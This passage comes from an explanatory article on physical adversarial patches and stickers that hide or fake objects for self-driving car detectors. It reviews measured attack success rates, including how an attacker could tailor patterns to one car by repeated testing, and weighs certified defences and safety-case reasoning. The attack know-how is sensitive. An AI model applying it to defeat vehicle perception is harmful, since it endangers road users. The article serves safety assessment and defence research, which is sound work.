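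With such a memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to succeed at every moment when the car could register it. An attacker who wants to create a false sign has to succeed only once. Let f be the chance of success at each moment and m the number of moments. If the moments are independent, the sign stays hidden with probability fᵐ, and a false sign appears with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ. With 20 moments, hiding a sign with 90 per cent success at each one works only

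0.9²⁰ ≈ 12 per cent

of the time. A false sign with just 10 per cent success at each moment appears

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 per cent

of the time.

Wang, Xie and colleagues used this reasoning to recalculate the success rates of earlier attacks, allowing the rates to vary with distance. Three hiding attacks had average success rates per frame of 47.5, 56.8 and 87.1 per cent against the networks they were designed for. Accounting for memory reduced these to 5.2, 6.6 and 45.1 per cent. For attacks transferred to other networks, the average fell from 39.1 to 12.6 per cent, while one published method for creating false stop signs reached 64.2 per cent. False signs are therefore the greater concern, and they could make a vehicle brake in moving traffic, but the team tested only hiding attacks on the four cars.

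The calculation depends heavily on how long a car needs to register a sign. At 25 mph, a car covers the last 30 metres before a sign in 2.7 seconds. If it needs a full second, it has fewer than three chances to register the sign, and an attack that succeeds 90 per cent of the time at each chance hides the sign on 75 per cent of approaches. If it needs only a single frame of 0.05 seconds, it has 54 chances, and the attack hides the sign on about one approach in 300. The team knew only that one second was enough, so they averaged over the whole range. A car driving at 5 mph has five times as many chances as one driving at 25 mph, so the rooftop test was harder for the attacker than a real street would be.

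Memory can't be the whole explanation either, because the one car without memory also resisted every attack, and the one that two attacks fooled had memory.

### Why the moments are not independent

A printed pattern, like the polished trailer, looks almost the same from one frame to the next. The attack with the 47.5 per cent average succeeded in long stretches, hiding the sign in 89 per cent of frames within 5 metres, 3 per cent between 15 and 20 metres, and 75 per cent between 25 and 30 metres. The cars' behaviour was also consistent, with each combination giving the same result in all three of its runs.

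Wang, Xie and colleagues allow for differences between distances but treat the moments within each stretch as independent. The opposite extreme is an attack that either works throughout an approach or not at all:

| Attack, with 20 moments | Independent moments | Fully dependent moments |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding a sign, 90% success at each | 12% | 90% |
| Creating a false sign, 10% success at each | 88% | 10% |

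The figures for real attacks lie between those in the two columns. Dependence helps an attacker who wants to hide something and hinders one who wants to create a false sign. Expectation over transformations is meant to produce this dependence, since a pattern that works in every view works throughout the approach. The figures that assume independence are therefore least reliable for the most effective hiding attacks.

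### From a missed sign to a missed stop

Several of the same researchers had already studied how misdetections affect a vehicle's driving. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) filmed printed stop signs from 45 metres down to 4 and measured how often four detectors missed them. They then fed those rates into a simulated vehicle with a tracker, planner and controller, driving at 25 to 35 mph. The most effective attack hid the sign in 71 per cent of frames on average, but no attack made the vehicle drive past the stop line in any case where it reliably stopped for a clean sign.

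Part of the explanation is that the 71 per cent overstates the attack's effect. The detector, YOLOv2, could not detect a clean sign beyond 20 metres. Averaged over the same distances, it missed the clean sign 66 per cent of the time, so the attack added only about 5 percentage points. An assessor who reads a success rate should always ask how often the detector misses the unaltered object.

The attacks also failed at the distances where the vehicle had to detect the sign. At 30 mph, the simulated vehicle needed about 15 metres to stop. Under one attack, YOLOv3 still detected the sign in 90 per cent of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker registered it in time for the vehicle to stop.

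When the team redesigned the attacks to account for braking distance, the share of runs in which the vehicle passed the stop line rose by about 70 percentage points on average. Against YOLOv5, the new attack succeeded in all ten runs at 35 mph but in only one at 25 mph. A patterned T-shirt that other researchers had designed to hide a pedestrian led to a collision in 47 per cent of runs before the redesign and 82 per cent afterwards. The finding that older attacks had no effect on driving therefore applies to stop signs but not to people.

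These simulations probably favoured the vehicle, because they dropped detections at random within each stretch of 5 metres instead of in runs.

Other parts of the driving system can also block an attack after perception has failed. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, placed patterns on simulated roads in front of three open-source driving systems that use cameras. Patterns designed to stop the vehicle worked against all three. Patterns designed to steer it out of its lane misled the networks of two systems, TCP and NEAT, but the vehicles stayed in their lanes because rules based on satellite positioning or the steering controller overrode the network. When the researchers switched off TCP's rules, the steering attack succeeded.

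Lighting also affected these attacks. A pattern made without allowing for the simulator's colours and light failed to stop TCP. Simulated daylight bleached even the successful patterns so badly that Wong and colleagues switched off realistic lighting on their surfaces, which helped the attacks succeed.

### Is the threat overstated or understated?

There is good reason to think that headlines about stickers blinding self-driving cars exaggerate the danger. Most published patterns failed on the four cars. The older success rates come largely from single frames, sometimes at distances where the detector would have missed a clean sign too. Trackers, sign memory and steering rules give a vehicle further chances to act correctly, and a robotaxi whose map includes the stop signs would have one more.

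But the 6.67 per cent is an average over cars, and an attacker needs to fool only one. Two of the six patterns worked every time against the vulnerable car's stop-sign function. The researchers found this by renting or borrowing cars and driving past printed signs, which took a little over two hours per model. An attacker could do the same and keep only the patterns that worked. Someone who obtained the car's software could also design a pattern for it directly, which should work better than one designed for a different network.

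Sign tests may also be a poor guide to the more dangerous cases. A car can remember a stop sign for a minute because the sign stays where it is, but it cannot safely assume that a pedestrian will stay still, and maps show neither pedestrians nor parked cars. Attackers can also use changing patterns instead of a fixed print. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an attack in which a vehicle ahead displays patterns chosen to suit the route. In simulation, the attack led the following vehicle to the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes, and the researchers also demonstrated it on a small physical car.

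Newer driving models are not obviously safer. *ReasonBreak* (2026) reports attacks that manipulated the path of Nvidia's Alpamayo 1 in 72 per cent of closed-loop tests and that of Alpamayo 1.5 in 48 per cent. These results are evidence against the idea that written reasoning makes a driving model immune to attack, but they do not establish what a printed object would do on a road.

Each reading is right about a different kind of attacker. A vandal who downloads a published pattern and sticks it on a sign will probably fail against most cars. The evidence is much less reassuring about an attacker who can test patterns on the target model, and a safety case has to cover that attacker too.

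### A test that would decide

The two readings differ on whether patterns adapted to a particular car would work. If such patterns also fail on most models, the threat is overstated, but if they work on cars that resisted the published patterns, black-box tests understate it. None of the studies above settles this, because none sent a full-size car with its own automatic braking towards an object designed for that car's software.

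*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) argues for closed-loop tests on real hardware, because even a high rate of missed detections may not change how the vehicle behaves. Platforms such as *MetAdv* (2025), which connects simulated attacks to physical vehicles, could help researchers choose which objects to test on a track. The final test would need a soft replica of a car or pedestrian that the vehicle can hit safely. It would also need the manufacturer's cooperation, so that an independent team can adapt the adversarial pattern to the installed software.

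The team should drive at ordinary speeds, from several directions, in noon sun, low sun, dusk and headlights. It should test a clean object, an adversarial one, and one with a meaningless pattern in similar colours, in random order. The meaningless pattern is needed because any strange decoration might confuse the detector. The main result should be whether the vehicle stops and, if it hits the object, how fast it is going. For false signs and obstacles, the team would count unnecessary braking instead. It should also log every frame, because only the lengths of the streaks of missed detections can show the size of the error in figures that treat misses as independent.

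By the 3/n rule, 60 runs without a failure would put the attack's success rate below 5 per cent for one object in one set of conditions. At the rooftop study's pace of about 20 runs an hour, this would take three hours. The light changes in that time, so the team would have to spread the runs over several days at the same time of day. Testing five objects in four kinds of light would already require 1,200 runs for each car model, a modest expense for a manufacturer but a large one for a university.

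Sixty safe stops would not guarantee a safe stop for the sixty-first object, so the team has to keep searching for a more effective pattern and report how much effort the search took. If it finds a pattern that reliably hides a stationary car, r_U is close to 1 for every vehicle that runs that software and meets the object at speed. The developer then has to change the system before arguing about how often attacks occur.

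## Whether robustness to physical objects can be certified

A certificate is a proof that a model's output stays correct for every input in a defined set, or does so with a stated probability. It can rule out adversarial patterns within a limited set of changes, which a failed search for such patterns cannot do. The proof holds even if the attacker knows the whole network, so a successful attack has to use an input outside the set.

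Let x be an image with the correct label y, and S(x) the set of altered versions that the proof covers. A certificate for a network f establishes that

f(x′) = y for every x′ in S(x)

Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of labelled test images that the network gets right and for which the proof succeeds. Certified accuracy is a lower limit on accuracy under the worst attack in the set. Accuracy measured under an actual attack is an upper limit, because a better attack could reduce it further. Each certificate applies to a single image.

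The practical value of a certificate depends on S(x), the set of altered versions of image x that the certificate covers. These may include images with small changes to any pixels, images with a patch of arbitrary content, or images changed as a whole, such as by rotation.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with an ordinary classifier and add random noise to many copies of an image. The classifier labels every copy, and the most common label wins. A small deliberate change has little effect on this vote because the noise is much larger. The winner provably stays the same for any change smaller than

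R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p_A is a lower bound on the winning label's share of the votes, and p_B is an upper bound on the runner-up's share. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, R is 1.16.

The size of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its pixels, with black as 0 and white as 1. A certificate with a radius of 1 covers turning one pixel from black to white, or changing 1,000 pixels by 8 of 255 brightness levels each. It does not cover an ordinary sticker. A sticker over 2 per cent of a 224 × 224 image also has about 1,000 pixels, and turning all of them from black to white is a change of about 32. The certificate does not cover a passing cloud either, because changing the brightness of the whole image by two levels exceeds a radius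 of 1.

Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5 and 12 per cent at a radius of 3. Each certificate required classifying 100,000 noisy copies of the image, which took 110 seconds. Labelling an image without a certificate required only 100 copies and took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier then abstained on 12 per cent of images. Each certificate also had up to a 0.1 per cent (10⁻³) chance of being wrong, which is large compared with a target of 10⁻⁷. In the best case, using three times as many copies would reduce that chance to 10⁻⁹.

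In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) object that such certificates largely cover changes that do not occur in reality. Their method finds the 500 training images most similar to the input, measures how these vary, and shapes the noise to match that variation. In a test on recognising smiles in portraits, it certified 92 per cent of images at a noise setting of 0.5, compared with 45 per cent for ordinary smoothing.

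The comparison makes the new method look better than it is, because the same setting produces different noise in the two methods and certifies a different set of changes. With the 100 noisy copies used per image, the certified region extends at most 0.75 standard deviations of the variation among the 500 similar images. A typical one of those images is at least 22 standard deviations away, measured over all their directions of variation together. The new method makes the certified changes more natural, but they are still small, and none of the tests used road scenes.

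### Two masks against one patch

A patch certificate allows large changes but confines them to a small area. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, let the attacker choose every pixel inside one square, anywhere in the image. The defender only needs an upper limit on the square's size. The method has four steps:

1. Cover one part of the image at a time, with masks placed so that at least one of them hides the whole patch wherever it is.
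2. If the classifier gives the same label for every masked image, return that label.
3. Otherwise, take each mask that led to a minority label and add every possible second mask. If the label never changes, return it.
4. If no minority label passes this test, return the majority label.

The proof requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. One of the first masks then removes the patch and gives the correct label, whatever the attacker does. If all the labels agree, they are correct. If they disagree, a wrong minority label fails the test in step 3, because one of the second masks removes the patch and restores the correct label. A correct minority label passes, because adding a second mask to an image without a patch doesn't change the label.

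If the masks are 64 pixels wide, six positions along each side of a 224-pixel image are enough to cover a 32-pixel patch wherever it lies. This gives 36 masks, and certifying an image means checking all 666 combinations of one or two masks. Set up for a patch covering 2 per cent of the image, PatchCleanser labelled 83.9 per cent of clean ImageNet images correctly and certified 62.1 per cent.

This certificate holds for any pixels the attacker chooses, which makes it much more useful on a road than a smoothing radius. It covers every print, and any change in the print's colours from light or viewing angle, as long as the patch still fits inside the square. It also covers a screen that shows a different picture in each frame.

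### Detecting the object despite the patch

*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to images with several labels, but a list containing "pedestrian" doesn't tell the planner where the person is.

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) certifies detectors against patches. It divides the image with 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines and, for each line, masks one side and then the other. An ordinary detector runs on the 120 masked images and the original, and the software merges the resulting boxes and removes duplicates. To certify that an object will be detected, the method checks whether, for every possible patch position, at least one masked image hides the patch but leaves enough of the object to detect.

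The table shows the percentage of objects certified against one square patch covering 1 per cent of the image. VOC and COCO are collections of everyday photos, and Swin and YOLOR are the detectors. At the settings used, the detectors found 80 per cent of VOC objects and 60 per cent of COCO objects in clean images.

| Position of the patch | VOC, Swin | VOC, YOLOR | COCO, YOLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
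| Far from the object | 68.0 | 58.9 | 41.5 |
| Close to the object | 55.2 | 46.7 | 28.8 |
| On the object | 22.5 | 18.0 | 15.5 |

The last row is the most relevant to a painted car or a patterned T-shirt, and there certification fails for about four objects in five. The definition of success is also generous, because a box counts if it overlaps any part of the object. A box around one wing mirror could make a vehicle brake, but it could also give the planner a poor estimate of distance. The certificate covers only attacks that hide objects, so an attacker may still be able to make the system detect objects that aren't there.

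The figure is low partly because the patch is large in physical terms. Suppose a camera has 1,920 × 1,080 pixels and a focal length of 2,000 pixels. One per cent of its image is a square 144 pixels wide, which spans 1.87 metres at a distance of 26 metres. A patch that size can cover the whole rear of a car, and no detector can find a completely hidden car. A 50-centimetre poster at the same distance fills only 0.07 per cent of the image, and it reaches 1 per cent when the vehicle is about 7 metres away. A developer should therefore fix the poster's physical size and let its size in pixels grow as the vehicle approaches. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues also tested their method on KITTI, a set of images recorded from a car, but they too defined the patch by its share of the image.

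The defence lowered average precision on clean images by only about 1 percentage point, but it has to run the detector 121 times per frame. With eight graphics processors and other optimisations, it took 40 milliseconds per VOC image. That is fast enough for ten frames a second, but a car with several cameras would need a lot of computing power to run it.

DetectorGuard, an older defence, raises an alert when it suspects an attack and leaves the response to the vehicle. It needed about twice the computing time of an undefended detector. With YOLOR on VOC, it raised a false alert on 5.2 per cent of clean images, about the same rate as the runtime monitor in the earlier false-alarm example. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of certificate to more images, including some that the classifier gets wrong.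 But as *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) points out, defences that only warn of a patch often trigger their fallback.

### Certifying an image that may already contain a patch

PatchCleanser's certificates apply to clean, labelled test images. On the road, images have no labels and may already contain a patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) certifies images as they arrive, assuming that each contains at most one patch of limited size. It uses combinations of up to four masks to distinguish clean images from patched ones, and applies a different test to each kind.

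On ImageNet, MRCert labelled 81.3 per cent of clean images correctly and certified 57.8 per cent against a 16-pixel patch and 39.5 per cent against a 32-pixel one. The team also attacked 500 images with actual patches. Of the attacked images that fooled the undefended classifier, MRCert recovered and certified the correct label for 35.1 per cent with the smaller patch and 24.8 per cent with the larger. PatchCURE, an earlier masking method, certified none of these images, because its test always fails when a patch has already caused a misclassification.

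Certifying the 50,000 validation images took 34 hours on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds each. Processing ten frames a second would require certification to run 24 times faster. Even at that speed, MRCert would only classify whole images, so it could not replace a certified detector in traffic.

A certified label can also be wrong, because the proof shows only that a patch has not changed the classifier's answer, which may have been wrong without any patch. If the classifier classifies the polished trailer as empty road under every combination of masks, the image receives a certificate. These certificates therefore address deliberate patches but not unfamiliar objects.

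### Rotation, brightness and camera position

For changes that affect the whole image, randomized smoothing can vary the size of the change instead of adding noise to the pixels. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) does this for rotation and translation. For rotation, the classifier labels copies of the image turned by random angles, the most common label becomes the output, and the certified radius is measured in degrees. If the angles have a standard deviation of 10 degrees and at least 95 per cent of the copies receive the same label, the formula gives a radius of about 16 degrees.

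The calculation assumes that turning an image by 10 degrees and then by 5 is the same as turning it by 15. For digital images this is only approximately true, because each rotation estimates new pixel values. Fischer and colleagues therefore bound the error and subtract it from the guarantee.

*General Lipschitz* (2023) covers changes in brightness, translations and combinations of the two. If random brightness shifts have a standard deviation of 20 levels and the classifier gives the same answer on 95 per cent of the shifted images, the certificate covers shifts of up to about 33 levels, provided that no pixel reaches pure black or white. Ordinary smoothing with a radius of 1 would not cover a shift of even two levels. The method can certify larger shifts because it assumes that every pixel changes by the same amount.

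*GSmooth* (2022) criticises earlier methods of this kind, including TSS (transformation-specific smoothing), for handling only simple changes that are easy to analyse, and proposes a more general method for complex ones. For example, when a car approaches a sign from the side, one edge of the sign looks smaller than the other and different parts of the background become visible, and rotating a flat image reproduces neither effect.

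Camera-motion smoothing uses software to render the scene from many slightly different camera positions or angles. The classifier labels each image, and the most common label becomes the prediction. The certified radius, within which the prediction should not change, is measured in centimetres or degrees of camera movement. The method requires a three-dimensional model of the scene, since a single photo doesn't show what is behind an object such as a parked van.

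Verification through rendered scenes uses a model of how a scene appears to the camera, and does not rely on majority votes over randomly altered inputs. A program uses the model to calculate the lowest and highest value each pixel can take over a range of camera positions. A second program then checks that the network's answer is correct for every image within those limits. The limits also include many images that no camera could take, so the check can fail even if the network is correct on every image that a camera could take from those positions. If the check succeeds, the proof applies to real images only as far as the model reproduces them, and the model may not reproduce wet paint or a polished trailer.

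### Robustness without a proof

Driving researchers more often measure robustness than prove it. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *NCGR*, study detectors that combine images from several cameras into a map seen from above. If a camera moves slightly on its mount, the detector looks for each object in the wrong part of the image. Their method learns to correct these positions. In a simulated test with five misaligned cameras, its detection score on the nuScenes driving data set was 39.69 per cent, compared with 28.00 for BEVFormer, the detector it builds on.

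This is useful evidence about a fault that real vehicles can have. But the result is an average over simulated misalignments, and the team also trained the method on simulated ones. A particular combination of angles might still cause the detector to miss a pedestrian. The search Wang and colleagues used to reduce BEVDet's precision to zero is better at finding such combinations, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exist.

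### What a stop-sign certificate covers

Suppose a developer has three certificates for one image of a stop sign. The sign is 75 centimetres wide and just fills the image. The first covers a square patch of up to 2 per cent of the image, the second a rotation of up to 10 degrees, and the third a uniform change in brightness of up to 33 levels.

| | Covered | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Sticker | One square up to 10.6 cm wide, with any picture, anywhere on the sign | Two stickers, or one strip of 2 × 50 cm |
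| Angle | The image turned by up to 10 degrees | The sign seen from the side |
| Light | The whole image brighter or darker by the same amount | A reflection or shadow across part of the sign |
| Time | This image | The next frame |

The strip has a smaller area than the square but doesn't fit inside it. The developer can add masks for other shapes or for a second patch, but this usually lowers the share of objects that can be certified. In a small ObjectSeeker test with two patches of 0.5 per cent each, only 5.1 per cent of objects were certified when the patches could be on the object. The team checked only a sample of the possible patch positions, so even this figure is not fully proven.

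Even together, the three certificates also don't cover changes that occur at the same time. A small sticker on a sign at dusk, for example, involves both a patch and a change in brightness, so the developer needs a single proof that covers both.

Each certificate covers only one frame, but certificates for several frames can be combined without assuming that misses are independent, which is an advantage over a measured success rate. In the earlier example with a pedestrian 40 metres ahead, the vehicle stops in time if it detects the pedestrian in three consecutive frames within the first fourteen. If three such frames are certified, the attacker cannot prevent those detections. The developer can count how many approaches in labelled video meet this condition. The overall share of certified frames cannot replace this count, because it doesn't show how those frames are distributed across the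 approaches.

This reasoning works for detectors that process each frame separately, but many newer ones also use earlier frames. Xie, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection* that clean earlier frames make an attack on a single frame less effective, but that errors can build up if the attack continues. A printed pattern stays in view as the vehicle approaches, so a certificate for such a detector would have to cover the whole sequence of frames.

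### Attackers in a safety case

Attackers decide how often their objects appear, so a developer cannot estimate u from traffic data. A safety case instead needs a claim about the worst that an attacker with stated capabilities can do.

The attacker model specifies what this person knows and can change. For example, the attacker might know all the software and place one flat object, up to 50 centimetres square and with any picture on it, on or near a stationary car. Let r_A be the chance of harm in an encounter with the worst object that this model allows. If a share c of approaches has enough certified frames for the vehicle to stop, then

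r_A ≤ (1 − c) + b

where b is the chance that something else fails, such as the brakes. The share c comes from a sample of approaches, so the developer also has to allow for sampling error and justify the claim that the sample resembles the road. The proof removes uncertainty about the attacker's pattern but not about the scene around it.

If c were 22.5 per cent, the best figure in the table for a patch on the object, r_A could be as high as 0.775. To keep harm from attacks below one event in 100 million hours, the developer would have to show that vehicles meet such an object less than once in about 78 million hours, which nobody can show for next year's attacks.

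The choice of attacker model needs its own justification. ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, provides a process for this. Engineers identify what needs protection, describe possible attacks, and rate the harm and feasibility of each. They can rate feasibility by the time, expertise, equipment, knowledge of the system and opportunity that an attack requires. The developer then decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk, and keeps looking for new weaknesses after release.

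Poster attacks rate as highly feasible on most of these points, since anyone can print a poster and reach a public road. Adapting the pattern to a particular car takes more skill, but it would be hard to justify excluding that attacker after the tests on rented cars. A feasibility rating is a judgement about effort, so the developer shouldn't convert "low" into a number and use it as u. If someone publishes a pattern that works, the developer has to update both the rating and the safety case the same day.

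### Whether narrow certificates are worth their cost

The main argument for certificates is that, as Cohen and colleagues point out, stronger attacks have defeated many uncertified defences that had looked effective in tests. A vehicle stays in service for years while attackers keep improving, but a proof doesn't weaken with time. An assessor can also see from a proof exactly which objects it excludes, but would have to guess this from a good test result.

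A certificate holds only for attacks within the limits its proof assumes, and an attacker can exceed them, for example by using two stickers if one fails. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can certify a defence against an attacker of unknown or unlimited ability. The computing power for 121 detector runs per frame could instead support a larger network or process data from a second sensor, which would also help on the many days without an attack. The proofs also allow the attacker pixel values that no printer could produce in real light, so some objects without a certificate may be safe in practice.

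Pixel-noise certificates seem too narrow to establish robustness to physical objects, because they exclude almost everything an attacker would put on a road. Patch certificates are more promising because they cover a real sticker as the viewpoint and light change. But they still hold for too few images to support the claim that a vehicle will stop for a car with a poster on it. They could support a narrower claim about objects beside the road if results on driving video were much better than those on everyday photos.

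An experiment could show whether patch certificates are worth the computing power they use. Engineers would build two versions of a driving detector for the same onboard computer, one with certified masking and one that uses that capacity for a larger network. They would first use driving video to count the approaches with enough frames certified against a poster of fixed physical size. Independent teams would then get the same time and budget to stop each version from braking for a soft replica car on a test track, using any printed objects. If two posters defeat the certified version as easily as one defeats the other version, the masking isn't worth the computing power. If the teams need to cover half the car, the certificate has made the attack much harder to carry out unnoticed, and the developer can justify a stricter attacker model in the safety case.
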